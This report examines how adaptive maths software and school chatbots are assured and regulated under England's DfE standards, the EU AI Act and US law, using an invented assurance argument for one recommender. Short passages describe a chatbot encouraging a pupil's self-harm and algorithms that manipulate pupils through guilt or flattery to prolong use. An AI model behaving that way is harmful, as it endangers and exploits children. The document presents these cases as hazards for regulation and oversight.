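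The company and the school should agree in advance when to withdraw the program, because a company that has just spent a year building it will be tempted to wait for more evidence. Their agreement should name the trigger, the person who decides, the deadline and what pupils will use instead. A fixed sequence of lessons is a good fallback, since sequences designed by experts have often worked as well as adaptive ones. Some triggers need no statistics. For example, if a chatbot encourages a pupil to harm herself, the school should switch it off that day.

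### An assurance argument for Ruth's program

In an assurance argument, a developer sets out their claims about a system, the evidence for each claim and the doubts that remain. The invented example below is for the maths recommender that Ruth uses.

The overall claim is that version 4.2 teaches fractions better than the publisher's fixed sequence, without an unacceptable rise in anxiety, when pupils aged 9 to 11 use it for three 20-minute lessons a week with a teacher present.

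| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The exercises are correct and test the right skills | Two teachers checked all 600 exercises and corrected nine | They checked only a sample of the chatbot's hints |
| Pupils seldom move on without the skill | Two weeks after reaching mastery, 352 of 400 pupils (88%) passed an unassisted quiz | 41 of the 52 pupils new to English passed (79%), against 89% of the others, a gap that could be due to chance |
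| The recommender improves learning | In a trial with 1,600 pupils, its users scored 0.12 SD higher on a delayed paper test than those on the fixed sequence (0.02 to 0.22) | The schools volunteered, and 12% of pupils missed the test |
| Pupils new to English benefit too | The 160 in the trial gained 0.05 SD (−0.26 to 0.36) | The trial can't show whether they gained or lost |
| It does not raise anxiety by more than 0.15 SD, the limit set in advance | The difference was 0.02 SD (−0.08 to 0.12) | Nobody measured sleep or use at home |
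| The school can detect a fault and withdraw the program | The company runs monthly quizzes, and in a rehearsal the school returned every class to the fixed sequence within a day | The alerts will miss small falls in small groups |

This evidence supports using the program for most pupils in the stated conditions. It does not support the claim about pupils new to English, and their lower quiz results are a reason for caution. The school could keep these pupils on the fixed sequence, or let them use the recommender while a teacher checks each skill before they move on. The publisher should remove the claim from its marketing until it has pooled results from more trials. If it releases version 5 with a new selection policy, the evidence on learning and anxiety will be out of date, but the review of the exercises will still apply to those that haven't changed.

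## Laws and standards for use in schools

No law in England, the European Union or the United States would require the publisher of Ruth's program to prepare an assurance argument like the one above. The binding rules that apply to most school software protect pupils' data. The most detailed requirements on learning and wellbeing are in guidance for England, which covers only generative AI (software that produces new text, images or other content).

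### England's standards for generative AI

The Department for Education's standards for England, *Generative AI* (2026), are mainly for companies that develop or supply software for schools and colleges, though schools can also use them to compare products. The department first published them in January 2025 and added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation on 19 January 2026.

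The standards are guidance, not law. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026), the minister Olivia Bailey called them expectations that products "should meet". Another government answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Schools*, described safeguards that developers "must meet". But the standards do not create their own fines, inspections or licences. They refer to laws that bind suppliers or schools, such as the Equality Act 2010 and UK data protection law. A supplier can ignore the guidance on when a chatbot should reveal an answer without breaking those laws.

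**Design and testing.** Developers should test a product with a diverse and realistic range of users, test every new version before release, and make sure it consistently works as intended. They should also have robust evidence for its stated purpose and any claims about its impact. The department does not specify how many pupils should be tested, a comparison between groups, or a test that pupils take without the product's help. If a product's stated purpose is to create personalised learning paths, its developer could argue that it only needs to show that different pupils get different paths.

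**Cognitive development.** A product should start with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. It should report to teachers how often pupils try to get it to do their work, for example by clicking a button that reveals the answer. Developers should publish a child-development impact plan with outcome measures and review dates. In the Turkish trial, pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm but learned no more than pupils using a textbook, so a product could follow the hints-first rule and still teach pupils nothing extra. The rule also discourages showing complete worked examples by default, although a pupil who has no idea how to begin may need one.

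**Emotional and social development.** A product should avoid phrases such as "I think", except in short role-play exercises. It should have time limits that pupils can't bypass, though the department doesn't suggest a length. Teachers can override a limit if they record why. They should also get reports on how long each pupil uses the product and how personal the conversations become, without seeing what the pupil wrote.

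**Mental health.** When a product detects signs of distress, it should direct the pupil to human help and, in more serious cases, alert the school's safeguarding lead. Developers should involve child mental health experts and publish a crisis protocol.

**Manipulation.** Products should not flatter pupils, motivate them through guilt or fear, or tell them their classmates have already finished. Developers should not design interactions to prolong use for engagement or revenue. A reminder algorithm would break both rules if it learned to make pupils feel guilty because that brought them back.

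None of this applies to a program that only selects exercises from a fixed bank. Its publisher could rank pupils publicly, set no time limits and replace the learner model without testing the new one, as long as it obeyed data protection and equality law. Yet such a program can move slow learners on too soon, even though it generates no text. If the publisher added a chatbot to give hints, the standards would cover the chatbot, but it is unclear whether they would also cover the selection of exercises.

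Suppliers can declare their own compliance. Teachmate (2026), whose platform is used by over 380,000 educators, published a table setting out how it meets each standard. Two of its executives had worked with the department to develop the standards, which probably helps the company understand them but does not replace an independent check. It is also still unclear what the standards mean in practice. In the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, researchers working with the department ask for examples of how the standards might apply to real products.

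### Which school software the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act is binding law. It bans a few uses of AI and places strict duties on uses that it classes as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text, which lists four such uses in education:

- deciding who gets into an educational institution, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process"
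- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can access
- monitoring students for cheating during tests

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the second item narrowly. Under this item, only systems that contribute to summative evaluation, which counts towards a grade or qualification, would be high-risk, and not those used only for formative evaluation, which helps a learner improve. The draft excludes adaptive systems that adjust the difficulty of materials, on the grounds that they generally don't make final decisions about a person's education. Ruth's program would therefore probably be excluded, although the item seems to describe it, since it evaluates her answers and uses the result to choose her next exercise.

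This interpretation is generous to suppliers. Elsewhere the draft says that evaluation results may be used to assign remedial modules or more advanced content. A pupil who spends a year on the wrong modules can fall behind without anyone making a final decision about her. The guidelines won't bind the courts, which could read the words about steering more broadly. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

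Small differences in use can determine whether a program is classified as high-risk. In the European Commission's list of examples, *Education and vocational training*, a learning assistant is high-risk if teachers use its end-of-unit reports to help decide grades. A tool that recommends whether a student belongs in a beginner, intermediate or advanced class is also high-risk. A language app that people choose to use on their own is not, unless it leads to a recognised qualification.

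A system with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk and does one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as averaging grades
- improving work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions
- preparing for an assessment

A supplier that relies on one of these exceptions must document its reasons and register the system. However, the exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people, which includes using personal data to predict their performance, as a learner model almost certainly does. Giving teachers the final decision doesn't exempt the system either, because under the draft guidelines human involvement does not change what a system is for.

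The simplest programs may fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A program that moves pupils on after three correct answers in a row would probably not count as AI. In simulations, however, this rule moved slow learners on before they had learned the skill more often than Bayesian knowledge tracing did.

### What suppliers and schools must do, and when

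The supplier of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, including risks to under-18s, and check its data for bias. The supplier must also keep technical records, design the system so that people can oversee it, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. In education, suppliers assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the product.

*Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (Springlex, 2024) requires schools that use these systems to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Schools must also tell students when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Public bodies must assess the effects on people's rights before they first use such a system.

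A school can take on the supplier's duties by accident. If it uses a program's reports for grades when the instructions exclude grading, it may have changed the program's purpose and become its legal provider.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. The main dates for schools are now:

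| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses in education | 2 December 2027 |
| Same rules for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market in December 2027 will come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly. The amendment also weakened the duty to train staff. Suppliers and schools must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

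Another change makes fairness audits easier by letting suppliers of lower-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct serious bias. Suppliers must show that other data would not be enough, restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete it afterwards. But the amendment explicitly creates no duty to look for bias in these systems.

### The ban on inferring emotions

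Since February 2025, nobody in the EU may sell or use AI to infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A system that qualifies for an exception will still count as high-risk from December 2027.

In guidelines published in 2025, the European Commission limited the ban on emotion recognition to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or typing rhythm. A camera that estimates whether a student is bored is therefore illegal, but a program may estimate the same thing from the student's clicks and wrong answers. It may also look for distress in what the student writes, as England's standards recommend.

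### Privacy, evidence and AI rules in the United States

American federal law protects pupils' data but does not require educational software to be effective. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13, though the Federal Trade Commission lets schools consent on parents' behalf when the data serves only an educational purpose. Amendments that companies had to follow by April 2026 require a written policy on how long they keep children's data and forbid them to keep it indefinitely. The Commission also proposed specific rules for educational technology but left them out of the final version.

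The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 binds schools that receive federal education money. A school may share records with a software company without parents' consent if the company does work that staff would otherwise do, stays under the school's direct control and uses the records only for that work. Parents can inspect their child's records and ask for corrections. If a company stores an estimate of a student's skill at fractions for a school, that estimate is probably one of those records.

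A third law, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, bars schools from requiring pupils to answer a federally funded survey about psychological problems without a parent's consent. A publisher that wants to measure anxiety may therefore need parents' consent first, a requirement it can avoid by not measuring anxiety.

The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 comes closest to requiring proof of learning. It defines four tiers of evidence:

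| Tier | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1, strong | One well-run randomised experiment with a statistically significant benefit |
| 2, moderate | The same from a comparison of similar groups without random assignment |
| 3, promising | The same from a correlational study that adjusts for differences between users and non-users |
| 4 | A rationale based on research, plus continuing efforts to study the effects |

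Schools must meet one of the top three tiers when they spend certain federal funds meant to improve struggling schools. The fourth tier is enough for many other federal programmes, and a district that buys software with its own money does not have to meet any tier.

One favourable study can be enough, even if others found no benefit. If a program has no effect and its publisher runs five independent trials, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%. The law also accepts "other relevant outcomes" besides student outcomes, which might allow a publisher to rely on a measure of engagement. It sets no expiry date for a study, so the evidence may come from an old version of the software.

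Federal guidance on AI adds little to these rules. In a July 2025 letter, the Education Department told schools they could spend federal grants on AI teaching materials, tutoring and career advice if they obeyed existing law. The letter recommends that educators lead the use of AI and that parents be involved, but it does not require a trial or a fairness test.

States have passed more specific laws. California's student privacy law of 2014, which many states copied, stops school software companies from selling pupils' information or using it for targeted advertising, but lets them use it for adaptive learning. A 2025 Ohio law required every school district to adopt a policy on AI by July 2026. In 2025, Nevada banned public schools from using AI in place of counsellors or psychologists for pupils' mental health. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to have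 a protocol for suicidal users and to remind children to take breaks. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, so it probably would not apply to a tutor that discusses only fractions.

### What voluntary schemes demand

Digital Promise, an American non-profit, certifies educational products. For its certificate in research-based design, a company must show how research on learning shaped its product. This requirement can expose a product with no theory behind it, but pupils may still learn nothing from a well-designed recommender. A separate certificate requires a study that meets the third tier of the federal evidence standards. Such a study uses data from real pupils, but any gains it finds may be due to the diligence of the software's heaviest users rather than to the software.

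Evidence for ESSA, a free website from Johns Hopkins University, rates programs by the federal tiers but applies stricter rules. It excludes studies shorter than 12 weeks and results from tests that the developers made. Medly's four-week trials would be too short to qualify. These rules remove some of the most favorable evidence, but a program can still earn a high rating for its exercises or teacher training even if its recommender adds nothing.

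### One maths program under each set of rules

Suppose a publisher sells Ruth's program in Leeds, Lyon and Cleveland. The program uses a statistical learner model to choose exercises from a fixed bank and sends teachers a weekly report on each pupil.

| Rules | Proof of learning | Fairness testing | Wellbeing checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English standards, without a chatbot | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
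| English standards, for an added chatbot (not binding) | Evidence for claims and stated purpose | Testing with diverse users | Time limits and detection of distress |
| UK and EU data protection law | None | No set test | Risk assessment for high-risk uses of data |
| EU AI Act, reports used only to plan practice | None | Allowed but not required | None, though the emotion ban applies |
| EU AI Act, reports used for grades (from December 2027) | None, but the system must be accurate enough for its purpose | Checks of data for bias | Management of risks to health and rights |
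| US federal privacy law | None | None | None |
| US evidence tiers 1 to 3 (some federal funds only) | One favourable study | None | None |

In Leeds, the publisher could avoid the most detailed requirements by leaving out the chatbot. In Lyon, the classification could depend on whether the instructions tell teachers to use the weekly report for grades. Even the high-risk rules would not require the publisher to compare pupils' learning with and without the program. Checking the data for bias might show that the model overestimates weak readers' ability, but it wouldn't show whether those pupils learn less.

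Only the school in Cleveland might need evidence that the program improves learning, and only if it used the relevant federal funds. The hypothetical trial with 1,600 pupils would probably meet the top tier, because its users learned more on average. The uncertain result for pupils new to English would not count against it. All three places ban discrimination in education, but those bans do not themselves require a publisher to check the program for discrimination before selling it.

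### Objections about cost and enforcement

Suppliers argue that such rules cost too much and are hard to follow. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate that complying costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. At the upper figure, a company with 500,000 pupils would pay about eight cents per pupil, while one with 1,000 pupils would pay about €40. The cost is therefore a real burden for small publishers and could push schools towards a few large ones.

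Companies also had to prepare without knowing what would count as compliance. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU businesses were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause. According to the amending regulation, delays to technical standards had made compliance harder than expected. Suppliers that follow these standards can presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements, but by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The missing standards were a good reason for some delay, though the delay leaves pupils without the high-risk protections until at least December 2027.

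Critics consider enforcement too weak. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, opposed the 2026 amendment as a retreat from existing protections. In 2023, more than 100 civil society groups asked lawmakers to stop letting suppliers decide that their own systems are not high-risk, which they saw as a loophole. Systems that profile people cannot use the exceptions, which limits suppliers' power, but suppliers still define what their products are for.

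The American law on pupils' privacy has a similar weakness. The main penalty for a school is the loss of federal funds, which the government never imposed in the law's first 50 years. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that individuals can't sue to enforce the law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies directly, as it did against Edmodo, but it usually does so only after they have misused children's data.

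A school in England can write the English standards into its contract without waiting for regulators. It can also require a test of what pupils have learned, taken without the system's help, and refuse to pay if the publisher changes the selection policy without notice. A single school may have too little bargaining power to get these terms, so a large group of schools or a national buyer is more likely to succeed.
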